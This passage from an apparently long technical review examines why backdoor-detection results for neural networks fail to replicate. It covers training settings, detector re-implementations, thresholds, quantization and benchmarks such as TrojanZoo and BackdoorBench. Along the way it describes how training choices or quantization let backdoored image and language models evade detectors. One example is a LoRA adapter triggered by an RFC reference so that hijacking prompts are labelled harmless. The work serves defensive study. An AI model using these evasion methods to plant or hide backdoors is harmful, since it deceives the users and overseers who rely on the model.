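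The clean twins allow a rough test of whether the learning-rate schedule affects false alarms. Across seven attacks, Neural Cleanse flagged 13 of the 34 twins trained with a cosine schedule and 3 of the 16 trained at a constant rate. The difference could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, $p = 0.21$). In total, Neural Cleanse flagged 16 of the 50 clean networks, or 32%, more than the one in five suggested by the rough calculation for ten-class networks.

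### How hard the victim was trained

More direct evidence that training affects detection comes from language models. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, planted backdoors in RoBERTa-base, a language model that they trained to classify text. They used two tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) and recognising hate speech (HSOL), and three kinds of trigger: a rare word, a natural sentence and an unusual sentence structure. For each combination they trained victims in three ways:

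| | Conservative | Moderate (default) | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning ratio | 0.5% | 3% | 3% |
| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |
| Training ends | When the ASR reaches 70% | When the ASR reaches 70% | At epoch 200 |
| Average ASR, by task and trigger | 74–91% | 75–98% | 75–100% |
| Clean accuracy | 92–95% | 92–95% | 91–95% |

They tested three model detectors. PICCOLO and DBS search for a piece of text that pushes the network towards one label, much as Neural Cleanse searches for a patch. The third, which they call the Meta Classifier, learns to recognise backdoored networks from simple statistics of each layer's weights, such as the average and the maximum. It learned from 100 networks trained with ordinary settings, half of them backdoored.

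All three detectors did reasonably well on a standard benchmark of 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI, a public competition in backdoor detection. PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored classifiers, with a false positive rate of 4%. DBS and the Meta Classifier each caught 69%, with false positive rates of 17% and zero respectively.

Yan and colleagues report that both conservative and aggressive training made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of 18 comparisons, which covered two tasks, three triggers and three detectors. In the most extreme, the Meta Classifier's detection rate on the hate-speech task fell from 100% to 0%. Aggressive training was better at evading DBS and the Meta Classifier, while conservative training was better at evading PICCOLO.

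Twelve out of 18 is not strong evidence by itself, since 18 coin flips give 12 or more heads about 12% of the time. But PICCOLO detected almost nothing on the sentiment task even with moderate training, so its rate could hardly fall further there. And a drop from 100% to 0% is far too large to dismiss as chance, if it was measured on more than a handful of networks. A bigger limitation is that these comparisons include only backdoored networks, so they don't measure false alarms.

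Yan and colleagues offer a different explanation for each kind of training. After aggressive training, the network responds only to the exact trigger and not to similar text, so a search that improves its guess in small steps gets no useful signal until the guess is nearly right. The weights have also moved much further from those of a clean network. The Meta Classifier was not trained on examples like that, so it fails even though the change is large. Qiu and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers: MNTD's scores collapsed when the clean networks were trained for longer.

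After conservative training, the search can reach the trigger, but the loss there is so high that a detector expecting a low loss would dismiss it. In one case study, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training. This explanation makes sense, but the value of 5.0 is odd. In a two-label task, every successful attack has a loss below 0.7. If at least 70% of attacks succeed, the failures would need an average loss of at least about 15 to produce an overall average of 5.0. That corresponds to a target-label probability of less than one in a million. The loss in the figure may not be the plain average that the paper defines.

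The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of each setting. Conservative training lowers both the poisoning ratio and the learning rate, so part of its effect may come from the lower ratio (see the previous section). Aggressive training keeps the ratio at 3%, so it is better evidence that training alone can hide a backdoor from a detector.

Yan and colleagues present these settings as tricks for an attacker, but a replicating team could use them by accident. The TrojAI networks used learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00004 and poisoning ratios from 1% to 10%, so the aggressive learning rate and the conservative ratio lie just outside a normal range. Only the 200 epochs are extreme. The stopping rule also matters, because someone who trains for a fixed number of epochs, as most people do, will often go well past an ASR of 70% and get a victim model that differs from the moderate ones here.

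### Backdoors that were never installed

In the most extreme case, the attack fails and there is no working backdoor to detect. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a May 2026 preprint by Lelle, describes an example. A LoRA adapter is a small file that modifies a large language model for a particular task, and people often download adapters trained by strangers. Lelle trained adapters for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 to label prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a model. The trigger was a reference to an internet standard, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which was meant to make the adapter label a hijacking attempt as harmless.

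Lelle added different numbers of poisoned examples to the 546 clean ones and tested a detector on the results. The detector puts 21 candidate phrases in front of hijacking attempts and records how often each phrase gets them labelled as harmless. One of its two scores is the difference in this rate between the most effective phrase and the average phrase.

| Poisoned examples | ASR | Detector's gap score |
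|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0% | 0.02 |
| 25 | 100% | 0.70 |
| 50 | 100% | 0.68 |

The detector does not distinguish the adapter trained with five poisoned examples from the clean one, which is correct because the poisoned adapter has no working backdoor. A benchmark that labels networks by their training data would still count this as a missed backdoor.

ASR and this detector's score agree partly because the score is itself based on attack success rates and the real trigger was among the 21 phrases. A detector that uses weights or activations could detect a trace of the five examples even if the attack failed. For a sample detector, missing the five examples lowers the TPR whether or not the attack worked, because they are poisoned either way. But methods such as Activation Clustering can hardly separate them from clean examples if the network never learned to treat them differently.

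Whether five examples are enough depends on the model and the training. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, five poisoned examples gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 58%. On the smaller model, 25 examples gave an ASR of 100% at the usual adapter rank, but only 53% on average when Lelle halved the rank, which limits how much the adapter can change the model.

At intermediate numbers of poisoned examples, chance strongly affects whether the attack succeeds. With 22 poisoned examples, the ASR averaged 69% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 22 points. Detection also becomes unreliable in this range. Lelle tested 30 adapters trained with 15 to 24 poisoned examples and set the threshold so that the detector flagged none of four clean adapters. When the candidate phrases included other references to internet standards, the detector caught all 30. Without them, it caught 25 or 26,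 depending on the score, and every adapter it missed was trained with 15 to 19 poisoned examples, where the average ASR was only 31% to 56%.

Image attacks in standard toolkits fail in the same way. Xu and colleagues trained eleven WaNet victims with BackdoorBench's supplied settings. Eight had an ASR of at least 94%, but the other three had between 37% and 75%. With the cosine schedule, all eleven passed the 90% threshold the researchers had set. The schedule may well be the reason, but the difference could also be due to chance ($p = 0.21$).

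Failed installations can account for a large gap without any fault in the detector. Let $s$ be the share of supposedly backdoored networks with a working backdoor, $d$ the detection rate on those networks and $f$ the share of the others that the detector flags. The measured detection rate is then

$$s\,d + (1-s)\,f .$$

If eight of eleven networks have a working backdoor, and the detector flags 95% of those ($d$) and 5% of the others ($f$), the measured detection rate is about 70%. A team that had not checked whether its backdoors worked would report a rate 25 points below the published one. The real effect on WaNet would probably be smaller, because the three weak networks still responded to the trigger some of the time.

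A network used as a clean control can also contain a weak backdoor. When Xu and colleagues poisoned ten of 50,000 images with the Blended attack, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 13%, compared with less than 3% for a network trained without the trigger. Poisoning the same number of images with BadNets or WaNet had almost no effect. If a team used such a Blended network as a clean control, a detection counted as a false alarm might be partly correct.

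Every detection rate should come with the attack success rate (ASR) of the networks it was measured on, because researchers use different thresholds for a successful attack. Yan and colleagues required an ASR of 70%, while Xu and colleagues required 90%. Of the six combinations of task and trigger that Yan and colleagues trained conservatively, only one had an average ASR above 90%, so most of those networks would not count as backdoored under the stricter threshold. An average can also hide failures. For example, eight networks at 97% and three at 55% average 86%, which suggests that the attack worked fairly well on all of them.

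Victim models can differ from the original ones even when their attack success rate (ASR) matches. Most of the aggressively trained language models had an ASR of 100%, higher than the moderate ones, and were often harder to detect. The team can also check clean accuracy by comparing it with that of a clean network trained with a well-tested recipe. The WaNet victims averaged 90.05% with the constant learning rate and 92.69% with the cosine schedule, so anyone with both figures could have seen that the constant-rate victims were undertrained.

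## How the detector was re-implemented and tuned

Two teams can run Neural Cleanse on the same trained network and disagree about whether it contains a backdoor. One team may have made a mistake when rewriting the code, the teams may have chosen different settings, or they may use different rules to turn the same scores into verdicts.

### Settings in the Neural Cleanse code

Neural Cleanse warns in its code repository that a wrong configuration has led to poor detection in several cases, and it offers help to anyone whose results fall far below the published ones. The software index Ecosyste.ms listed four open issues for the repository in August 2024 and no change to the code since February 2020.

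Users have to configure two programs, the trigger search and the outlier test. The trigger search needs the input size, the preprocessing method and the number of labels. Users can also change its learning rate, batch size, number of images per iteration, number of iterations and initial weight $\lambda$, although the developers say most of the preset values suited every model they tested. The outlier test needs the image shape, the number of labels and the folder that holds the reconstructed triggers.

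The outlier test compares only the triggers in that folder, so an incomplete folder can change the verdict without an error message. Suppose a ten-class network has a backdoor, and the target class has a trigger norm of 16. The other nine classes have norms of 50, 54, 58, 62, 64, 66, 70, 74 and 80. To save time, a user searches only four classes, which the code allows.

| Norms in the folder | Median | Scaled MAD | Index of the target class | Verdict |
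|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 63 | 11.9 | 3.96 | Backdoored |
| 16, 50, 66, 80 | 58 | 22.2 | 1.89 | Clean |

The search found the same small trigger both times, but with only four norms, the typical distance from the median is nearly twice as large, and the index falls below 2.

A wrong preprocessing setting is harder to trace. If a network expects pixel values between 0 and 1 but the search lets the trigger's colours go up to 255, a mask value of 1/255 is enough to turn a black pixel white. The anomaly index would not change if every norm shrank by the same factor, but the search can also create pixels 255 times brighter than any in the training data, and the network may respond to them in ways unrelated to the backdoor.

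### Rewriting the code

The developers tested their code with TensorFlow 1.10 and Python 2.7 and 3.6, so a team with newer software often has to rewrite it, as Raj and colleagues did for their tests on transformers. Some errors in a rewrite don't stop the program. For example, the new code might penalise the average of the mask values, where the original penalises their sum. This makes the penalty on a 32 by 32 image 1,024 times weaker at the same $\lambda$. The original method adjusts $\lambda$ during the search, which may partly compensate for the error, but a rewrite with a fixed $\lambda$ can't do this.

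The organisers of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to tell backdoored networks from clean ones, wrote their own PyTorch version of Neural Cleanse. They also adapted ABS, because its PyTorch code worked only for certain architectures. Mantas Mazeika, one of the organisers, described this work on the competition's forum after a participant asked how well-known detectors had scored (amsqr, 2022, *Baseline scores*). Mazeika said the organisers planned to ask each detector's original authors to verify the new versions but had not yet done so, which was the main reason the scores were not on the leaderboards.

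It is unclear whether this check took place. A month later, *Test Leaderboards Released & Workshop Schedule* (mmazeika, 2022) announced that the organisers would add both detectors within days, but did not mention the original authors. The competition's final report, *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023), gives the scores but does not mention a check. Neural Cleanse had an AUROC of 0.737, ABS 0.629 and MNTD 0.634, while the winning team reached 0.9998.

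These low scores are weak evidence of an error in the rewritten code, though they don't rule one out. The organisers deliberately made their backdoors hard to detect by starting from a clean network and penalising changes that would distinguish the backdoored network from it. In another part of the competition, a similar method lowered the best AUROC among three other baseline detectors from 0.941 to 0.739. A quarter of the networks were also vision transformers, on which Neural Cleanse tends to do worse. Anyone who cites 0.737 as the performance of Neural Cleanse is citing the score of an apparently unverified version on backdoors designed to evade detection.

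A team can check its re-implementation of a detector on a case with a known answer. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) re-implemented ABS because its attack needed access to ABS's internal workings, and warned that this version might differ from the original. The re-implementation was first run on a standard attack, which it detected with close to 100% accuracy, in line with the ABS paper. This makes it more credible that the paper's modified attack, rather than a bug, lowered the detection rate to 40%. A re-implementation of Neural Cleanse can be checked similarly on the sample network in the Neural Cleanse repository, where a correct version should give an anomaly index near the published 3.65.

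Using the original program avoids such errors but can restrict the test. *NNoculation* (2020) could compare its own method with ABS on only one of its backdoored networks, because it had ABS only as an executable that worked on CIFAR-10.

### Default or tuned settings

Even with correct code, a team has to decide whether to adapt the settings to its own networks. Abad and colleagues used the defaults in each defense's official code, which they consider the only fair and realistic option. They concede that they probably underestimated several defenses as a result. Most developers had found their settings by experiment and gave no clear method for choosing them in a new situation.

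To measure how well the defaults carry over, Abad and colleagues calculated how much the attack success rate after each defense varied between MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They used the average deviation from the mean, which would be 33 points for rates of 10%, 20% and 90%. Only three defenses had an average deviation near zero, and this didn't mean that they worked. On ImageNet-1K, two of them reduced clean accuracy to almost nothing and the third failed completely. The comparison also can't be used to estimate how much tuning would help, because the datasets differ in difficulty as well as in the settings they need.

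Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, did not treat all detectors the same way. A semantic backdoor responds to a natural kind of image instead of an added pattern. To plant one, they added images of an unrelated category to one class. Their main tests used pools of 14 clean and 14 backdoored networks, and they scored each detector by Youden's J, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and with adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small, deliberate distortions of its inputs.

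| Detector | Settings | J, ordinary training | J, weaker adversarial training | J, stronger adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-Arm | Defaults | 0.36 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| DFTND | Defaults, threshold of 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SODA | Best of the recommended settings | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| SCALE-UP, on test images | Best threshold for each pool | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Berta and colleagues' method, on test images | Threshold from the other networks in the pool | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

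DFTND classified every network as clean because its highest score was 14.22, far below its threshold of 100. Its J was therefore zero regardless of whether the backdoored networks had higher scores than the clean ones. A lower threshold might have separated the two groups.

Berta and colleagues treated SCALE-UP much more favourably. It normally flags individual images, so they combined its scores over a set of images into one score per network. They tried four ways of combining the scores, including the average and the maximum, and reported the best. They also chose the threshold that gave the highest J on the same networks. A defender could not do this without already knowing which networks contain backdoors.

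This choice can make even a useless detector look informative. If the scores of $n$ clean and $n$ backdoored networks are random, the best threshold still gives an average J of

$$\frac{1}{2n}\left(\frac{4^n}{\binom{2n}{n}} - 1\right),$$

which is 0.20 for $n = 14$. SCALE-UP's values of 0.21, 0.21 and 0.14 are therefore about what random scores would give, even before the choice among four ways of combining them. Since the conversion favoured SCALE-UP and it still did badly, the results are good evidence that this version doesn't detect semantic backdoors. They say little about the original method, which examines images that may contain a trigger. Berta and colleagues had no access to such images in their scenario.

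Berta and colleagues judged their own method more strictly in one respect, because they set the threshold for each network without using that network. But they compared 100 combinations of image set, distance measure and averaging method on several pools, including some in the table, before choosing the distance measure and averaging method for the table. None of the competing detectors was tuned with a search of that size.

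Default settings favour detectors whose developers worked with similar networks, or whose settings matter little. Results with these settings show what a user without any known backdoored networks can realistically expect. Tuning favours detectors with many adjustable settings, and its results are closer to the best a method can achieve. Abad and colleagues recommend that researchers who tune one defense put the same effort into tuning each of the others. Participants in the Trojan Detection Challenge had labelled networks to train on and, according to its *FAQ*, could test five submissions a day on a validation set. Tuning may explain part of their lead over Neural Cleanse, since Mazeika and colleagues note that it benefits detectors that search for triggers.

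### How much clean data the detector gets

Detectors need very different amounts of clean data. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) report detection rates above 90% in most cases with one clean image per class, and say that Neural Cleanse needs many. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* introduced DFTND for defenders with no data. Participants in the Trojan Detection Challenge, by contrast, could use all of CIFAR-10 and the other datasets, because the organisers did not consider limits on clean data very relevant or realistic.

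For Neural Cleanse, too few images can make clean classes look suspicious. Suppose a patch moves 80% of all images into one clean class. The probability that it moves all of ten randomly chosen images there is $0.8^{10}$, or 11%. For 100 images it is about two in ten billion. A search that uses only ten images can therefore find small patches that work on those ten but fail on most others. The clean classes then get smaller norms, and the target class stands out less.

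Teams also use the images differently. *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gave Neural Cleanse all its validation images and continued the search until the trigger worked on 99% of them. If the search stopped as soon as the trigger reached 99%, it may have missed smaller triggers that a longer search would have found.

A new detector can also have an advantage because it uses more data. MMBD needs no clean images, but Yang and colleagues gave their improved version, MMBD with CSO, a small clean set. Its higher detection rates therefore help only defenders who have such images. Many defenses also require the clean images to come from the training set itself, which Abad and colleagues consider unrealistic for people who download models from public collections.

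### From a score to a verdict

The threshold can change a published detection rate even if every score stays the same. Suppose a sample detector's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0 for clean images and 2 for poisoned ones. Its AUROC is 0.92. On CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, it gives these results:

| FPR | Threshold | TPR | Poisoned images caught | Clean images flagged |
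|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 37% | 186 | 495 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 64% | 319 | 2,475 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 76% | 382 | 4,950 |

If the original paper reports the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 10% and a replication reports it at 1%, the true positive rate falls from 76% to 37% even though the detector and the network are the same.

Two teams that aim for an FPR of 1% can set different thresholds if they have few clean images. With 100 clean images, a team would set the threshold at the highest clean score. The true FPR would then lie between 0.03% and 3.6% with 95% probability, which corresponds to a TPR of 7% to 58% for this detector. With 10,000 clean images, the TPR would be between 34% and 40%.

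Some scoring rules count a detection even if the detector names the wrong target class, as Neural Cleanse did for ViT and DeiT on GTSRB, but others do not. In the tests for *Semantic Host-free Trojan Attack* (2021), Neural Cleanse never identified the right class on GTSRB or CIFAR-10, yet it flagged some of the networks because of other classes. When Neural Cleanse found the right target class for only two of eight backdoored networks, *NNoculation* supplied the correct class for the other six and then measured how well the detector removed the backdoor. This is a fair test of the repair step, but the results depend on knowing the correct class, which a real defender would not.

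### Detection after quantization

Many users store a network's weights with less precision to save memory and computing time, a step called quantization. Weights normally use 32 bits each (FP32). An 8-bit format (INT8) allows 256 values, and a 4-bit format (INT4) only 16. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested five defenses at all three precisions and report that INT8 lowered every defense's detection rate to 0%, while the backdoors kept working.

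The drop is smaller than it sounds. Pandey and Ye trained one backdoored ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and one on GTSRB, so the five defenses produced ten verdicts at each level. At full precision, only two of the ten were detections, both by Neural Cleanse. The other four defenses had already failed before quantization:

| | Attack success rate, FP32 / INT8 / INT4 | Clean accuracy, FP32 / INT8 / INT4 | Neural Cleanse, FP32 / INT8 / INT4 |
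|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.8% / 99.8% / 91.0% | 90.8% / 90.8% / 52.7% | Detected / missed / missed |
| GTSRB | 99.4% / 99.4% / 99.3% | 96.0% / 96.0% / 95.6% | Detected / missed / detected |

The way Pandey and Ye applied the defenses is a more likely cause of these earlier failures than the unsuitable settings they suggest. Their published procedure gives each defense only clean images. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures are designed to detect poisoned images, and this input contained none. STRIP flagged a network if more than 5% of the images had an entropy below the 5th percentile for clean images, but about 5% of clean images fall below that value by definition. Fine-pruning is a repair method that Pandey and Ye turned into a detector by counting inactive neurons.

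Neural Cleanse went from two detections to none after INT8 quantization, but quantization probably didn't hide the backdoor. On the full-precision CIFAR-10 network, the target class had a norm of 215.6 and the median was 282.1. After quantization, all ten classes had a norm of 27.9. Pandey and Ye think the coarser weights created flat regions and jumps, which led the search to the same poor solution for every class.

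A simpler explanation is that the search received no information from the network. Pandey and Ye used PyTorch's dynamic quantization, which by default converts only the final layer of a ResNet-18. PyTorch's 8-bit layers do not support the gradient calculations that Neural Cleanse uses to improve its trigger. Without those gradients, only the size penalty would change the mask, and it would do so in the same way for every class. The results fit this explanation. Clean accuracy and attack success were the same as before quantization to one decimal place, so the network had hardly changed. If patches with a norm of 27.9 moved images into every class, they should also have worked at full precision, where the search found only much larger ones.

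The outlier test can't give a meaningful result when all ten norms are identical. The median absolute deviation is zero, so the anomaly index is zero divided by zero. In most programming languages, this value does not count as greater than 2, so a program that doesn't check for this case will report the network as clean.

The INT4 results also suggest that low precision alone isn't the problem. Pandey and Ye rounded the weights to 4-bit values but kept the calculations in 32-bit arithmetic, so gradients were available. Neural Cleanse then detected the backdoor on GTSRB, although INT4 is much coarser than INT8. It missed the backdoor on CIFAR-10, where rounding had reduced clean accuracy to 52.7%. Testing 8-bit values the same way would show whether INT8 itself makes backdoors harder to detect.

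Pandey and Ye advise defenders to run detectors before quantization. This avoids the gradient problem, but it fails if the attacker designed the backdoor to become active only after quantization. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) tested such an attack, and Neural Cleanse generally classified the full-precision networks as clean. It also missed backdoors in some quantized networks, even though the trigger it reconstructed was sometimes close to the real one. The paper attributes this to the detector's instability and says its settings need careful tuning for each dataset, network and trigger.

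## How replication studies and benchmarks report the gaps

Readers can check a detector's published figure against four kinds of publication: replication studies that rerun other people's code and count how often it works, benchmarks with common settings, literature surveys, and papers on new detectors that rerun older ones for comparison. These publications address different questions and don't always report the published figure alongside the new one.

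### Running other people's code

Olszewski and colleagues measured how much published machine-learning security research other people can rerun. They examined 744 papers from four leading conferences between 2013 and 2022. The papers include work on malware, password guessing and web traffic, so the results describe a much wider field than backdoor detection. Code was available for 298 papers, or 40%. The team followed each repository's instructions, spent up to an hour on setup and debugging, and trained models for up to ten hours.

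| Outcome | Reported share | Repositories, added up over the four conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Did not run | 56% | 166 |
| Ran and gave the claimed results | 20% | 59 |
| Ran and gave different results | 4% | 11 |
| Ran, but with missing arguments, files or outputs | 18% | 66 |

The counts add up to 302 instead of 298, and 66 repositories would be 22%, not 18%, so the shares are approximate.

Only 70 repositories produced output that the team could compare with the paper, and 59 of those (84%) gave the claimed results. The 84% may not apply to the rest, because researchers who publish working code may be more careful with their experiments. The overall reproduction rate of 20% does not mean that the other 80% of results were wrong, since most of those repositories produced no output that could be compared.

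The time limits would make backdoor detectors hard to replicate. The team used ordinary processors unless the authors specified other hardware, such as a graphics card. If a model detector's test needs 20 newly trained networks, ten hours allows half an hour for each, which could easily leave them undertrained. Supplying already trained networks would solve this problem, but only 17% of the repositories included one.

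### Committees that check the code

Some conferences have artifact evaluation committees, whose members try out the code and data of accepted papers and award badges. USENIX Security introduced one in 2020, and Olszewski and colleagues tested whether code had become more available at the four conferences since then. They compared the periods before and after 2020 using a permutation test with 10,000 shuffles and found $p = 0.068$, so they did not reject the hypothesis of no difference.

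This result concerns whether authors shared code, not whether it worked. It is also only weak evidence that the committees had no effect on sharing. USENIX Security was the only one of the four conferences with a committee during the study period, so pooling it with the others would dilute any effect. The test also has little data. If the team shuffled the ten yearly shares, as their description suggests, there were only 120 ways to choose three of them, and $p = 0.068$ means that about eight of these gave a larger difference than the real one. At USENIX Security, code that had gone through the committee seemed to run more often, but there were too few cases to test this.

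*Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extended the study to 2,009 papers from four other conferences. ACSAC and WiSec had had committees since 2017, while AsiaCCS and EuroS&P had none. Only 579 papers came with code or data, and about 35% of those artifacts ran. Another 11% needed hardware or licences that the team did not have.

In the abstract, the researchers say that 3.9% of the papers produced a reproducible artifact. These 78 papers had code that ran and was designed to reproduce the paper's results, but the results did not necessarily match. The team also accepted results within 10% of the published value, while the earlier study used 5%, so the two studies' reproduction rates are not directly comparable.

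The machine-learning papers did about as well as before. Of the 324 in the new study, 115 had artifacts, and 39% of those ran, compared with 44% in the first study. With samples of this size, a five-point difference could easily be due to chance.

The follow-up gives better evidence on committees because it compares artifacts within the same conference. At ACSAC, artifacts that had gone through the committee ran more often than those that hadn't, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 54 percentage points for the difference. At WiSec, the interval was −18 to 27 points, so the committee may have made no difference. The results could differ because ACSAC's reviewers spend a month in contact with the authors, who can fix problems as they come up, whereas WiSec's reviewers try the submission and report the outcome. But authors decide whether to submit, and those with good code may be more willing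 to.

Code that earned the highest badge, for reproduced results, may still fail to run later. The team could not run about a quarter of the 22 artifacts with that badge. Another paper had all three badges, but its online code produced only supplementary figures. A badge on a detector's paper is therefore good evidence that someone once got the code to work, but a team that cannot run it today has not necessarily made a mistake.

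### TrojanZoo

A benchmark replaces each paper's own networks, triggers and code with a common set. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built *TrojanZoo* because researchers had tested attacks with triggers of different shapes, sizes and transparency, so their results could not be compared. *TrojanZoo* includes 8 attacks and 14 defenses, all for image classifiers. In each setting, Pang and colleagues trained ten backdoored networks and tested each with 100 pairs of clean and triggered images.

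They found that every kind of defense had a weakness. Retraining a network to withstand small distortions, for example, removed most backdoors but cost about 11 points of clean accuracy. Sample detectors were fast but worked against only some attacks. The results for STRIP, at an FPR of 5%, show how large the differences were:

| Attack | TPR of STRIP |
|---|---|
| BadNets | 7% |
| TrojanNN, which designs the trigger to activate chosen neurons | 13% |
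| Reflection backdoor, which uses a reflected image as the trigger | 34% |
| Latent backdoor, which ties the trigger to an internal representation | 91% |
| IMC, which optimises the trigger and the network together | 99% |

In the benchmark, STRIP was almost useless against BadNets. At an FPR of 5%, it caught close to the 5% of triggered images that random flagging would catch. In the original paper, it caught all 2,000 triggered images on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 1%. The threshold can't explain this gap, because a looser FPR should raise the TPR. Failed attacks probably can't explain it either, since BadNets had an ASR of 93% in the benchmark's main tests of defenses.

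Pang and colleagues explain that STRIP did well against the latent backdoor and IMC because those attacks' triggers still dominate the prediction after the detector blends the image with others. This suggests that the BadNets trigger was too weak to do so. But Gao and colleagues also used a small patch, and theirs was evidently strong enough. The training, the trigger or the blending code must differ between the two studies. The benchmark's table lists only the new rates, so readers have no reason to look for the difference.

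Neural Cleanse came much closer to its published results. Its average anomaly index for BadNets networks was 3.08, and Wang and colleagues had reported values above 3. But the average can be above the detection threshold of 2 even when some networks fall below it. For the latent backdoor, the index averaged 2.12 ± 0.20. If the margin is a standard deviation, as in the paper's other tables, and the index varies roughly normally, Neural Cleanse would miss about a quarter of these networks.

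Two of the 14 defenses, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, do not appear in the main results. Pang and colleagues assume a defender who receives a trained network without the poisoned training data, so they treat Activation Clustering as a filter for incoming images. Even a very low true positive rate in this role would not contradict Chen and colleagues' claim about finding poison in a training set.

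The benchmark is more useful for measuring the effect of a single choice, because Pang and colleagues can change one part and keep the rest. For example, they compared three ways of combining clean and triggered images during training. BadNets had an ASR of 72% when each training batch got its own triggered images, but 59% when they shuffled the triggered images into the whole dataset. When they computed a separate loss for the triggered images and gave it a weight of 1%, the ASR was 22%. Two teams could therefore both use a mixing coefficient of 1% and get very different victim models.

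### BackdoorBench

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a larger benchmark with 20 attacks and 32 defenses. Wu and colleagues tested 12 of the attacks against 16 of the defenses on four datasets and four kinds of network, at five poisoning ratios from 0.1% to 10%. Every combination would give 15,360 pairs of attack and defense, but the paper reports 11,492. Some of the missing pairs can't exist, since a clean-label attack with one target class can poison at most 1% of CIFAR-100.

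Most defenses removed BadNets easily, but Blended, an attack almost as old, resisted most of them on all four datasets. Most defenses also did much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three datasets with fewer classes. A detector tested on BadNets and CIFAR-10 has passed one of the easiest tests, so its detection rate will probably fall in a broader replication.

BackdoorBench does not score sample detectors by how much poison they find. It retrains the network on the remaining data and measures the ASR and clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues combine the two in the defense effectiveness rate:

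$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\, \Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}) - \max(0,\, \Delta_{\mathrm{Acc}}) + 1}{2},$$

where $\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}$ and $\Delta_{\mathrm{Acc}}$ are the drops in attack success and clean accuracy. A defense that changes nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores close to 1.

A detector with a constant TPR can get either score. Suppose it always catches 90% of the poisoned images in CIFAR-10 without false alarms:

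| Poisoning ratio | Poisoned images | Left after filtering | Likely ASR after retraining | Likely DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 5 | Near zero | Near 1 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 500 | Near 100% | Near 0.5 |

In one of the benchmark's main findings, Wu and colleagues report that the attack success rate after filtering with Activation Clustering or Spectral Signatures usually rises with the poisoning ratio. They suggest that the detectors miss more poisoned images when there are more to find. The number missed would rise even if the detectors always caught the same share, so the finding is compatible with the drop in true positive rate at high ratios that Yuan and colleagues measured directly, but does not confirm it.

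Wu and colleagues' benchmark leaves out methods that are hard to reproduce, either because they have too many settings or because their results vary even when the settings stay the same. This is sensible for a shared tool, but the detectors most likely to give different results in a replication may be missing. Even if all 32 defenses in the benchmark worked well, readers would learn little about the ones that were rejected.

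Users can download the code, the poisoned data and the trained networks, so a team can test its own version of a detector on the same networks. But studies that reuse the networks also inherit any faults in their training, such as the learning-rate schedule that left three attacks undertrained.

Like TrojanZoo's tables, the BackdoorBench leaderboard lists the benchmark's own results. Readers can compare two detectors under the same conditions, but to see how far either falls short of its published rate, they have to look up the original paper and check that the network, poisoning ratio, trigger and measure match. For detectors that flag poisoned samples, at least the measure usually differs between BackdoorBench and the original paper.

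### Surveys of the literature

A survey of published tests can show which claims the evidence covers without anyone rerunning a detector. Abad and colleagues reviewed the tests in 183 defense papers. About 80% of the papers shared code, over 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 58% considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and designs the backdoor to evade it.

The share of papers with code is twice the 40% in the first study by Olszewski and colleagues. Backdoor research may be more open than machine-learning security in general, but the two groups of papers also differ in age and venue. Shared code also does not always run. If backdoor-defense code ran only as often as code in the wider field, fewer than half of the roughly 146 repositories would work.

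The other two figures show how often a later test may go beyond the original one. For example, around 77 of the 183 papers did not consider an adaptive attacker, so a successful adaptive attack would not contradict their detection rates. The survey can't show which papers' figures are wrong, because that takes new experiments, and Abad and colleagues ran those for only some of the defenses.

### Explanations in papers that rerun older detectors

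Many gaps appear only in the comparison tables of papers about something else, usually a new detector. Their authors often offer a reason for the unexpected result, but few of them test it properly:

| Paper | Unexpected result | Proposed cause | Did they test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Unicorn and BTI-DBF fall short of their published rates | Low poisoning ratio | Only on a different detector |
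| Yuan and colleagues | Activation Clustering finds no BadNets poison | High poisoning ratio | Partly; the test also changed the source classes |
| Raj and colleagues | Neural Cleanse fails on two vision transformers | The transformers process images in patches | No; they measured how poor the reconstructed triggers were |
| Pandey and Ye | Four of five defenses fail before quantization | Unsuitable settings | No |
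| Xu and colleagues | Defenses make WaNet victims more accurate | Learning-rate schedule in the attack's configuration | Yes, by swapping the schedules of two attacks |

The explanation by Xu and colleagues is much better supported than the others because their experiment could have refuted it. But an untested explanation can still be right. Yang and colleagues at least quote the original rates and the ratio at which the Unicorn team measured them, so readers can see the gap and a plausible reason for it. To test that reason, they would have had to run Unicorn on their own BadNets networks at the original 5% ratio. A rate near 95% would have supported their explanation, while one near 54% would have suggested that the gap came from the networks, the code or the settings.

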